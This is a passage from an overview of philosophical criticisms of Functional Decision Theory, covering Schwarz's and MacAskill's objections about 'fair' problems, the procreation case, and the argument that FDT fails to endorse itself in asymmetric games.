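Yudkowsky and Soares accept these costs because they think FDT's followers get more of what they want overall. They ask whether we would want a beloved daughter to follow a theory that leaves her poorer. No theory wins everywhere, since someone could reward or punish people just for following a particular theory. They therefore restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem. They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely.

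Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, followers of EDT will often do better than those of FDT. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what the predictor has already put in the box. If it means subjunctive dependence, FDT may win, but only someone who already favours FDT has a reason to use that standard. MacAskill makes a similar complaint, and adds that the best procedure for a person to follow isn't necessarily the correct standard for judging her acts.

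*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that critics who object to the idea of fair problems would never apply such scrutiny to any other way of making decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the idea to claim that FDT is superior, so it is reasonable to ask which problems count as fair.

Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make people's lives worse. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A follower of CDT in his position would have none and be happier.

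One defender, in a comment on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory*, accepts the result and says that winning agents would have children. A defender could also call the problem unfair, because the man's existence depends on what his father did. But the outcome of the twin prisoners' dilemma likewise depends on what the twin does, and Yudkowsky and Soares count that case in FDT's favour.

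Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise CDT because, by its own standard, people who expect to meet predictors should stop following it. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that the version of FDT in their paper has the same fault, because in some simple games a follower who knew in advance that she would play would switch to updateless decision theory. In a later note, the author says the objection may not apply to the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the function's output is a whole policy.

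Schwarz thinks we can get many of FDT's practical benefits by changing what people care about. If each twin cares as much about the other's prison sentence as about her own, then under CDT both should stay silent. If a victim would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit, then under CDT he should refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Such people would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but Schwarz doesn't think this matters much, because such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.
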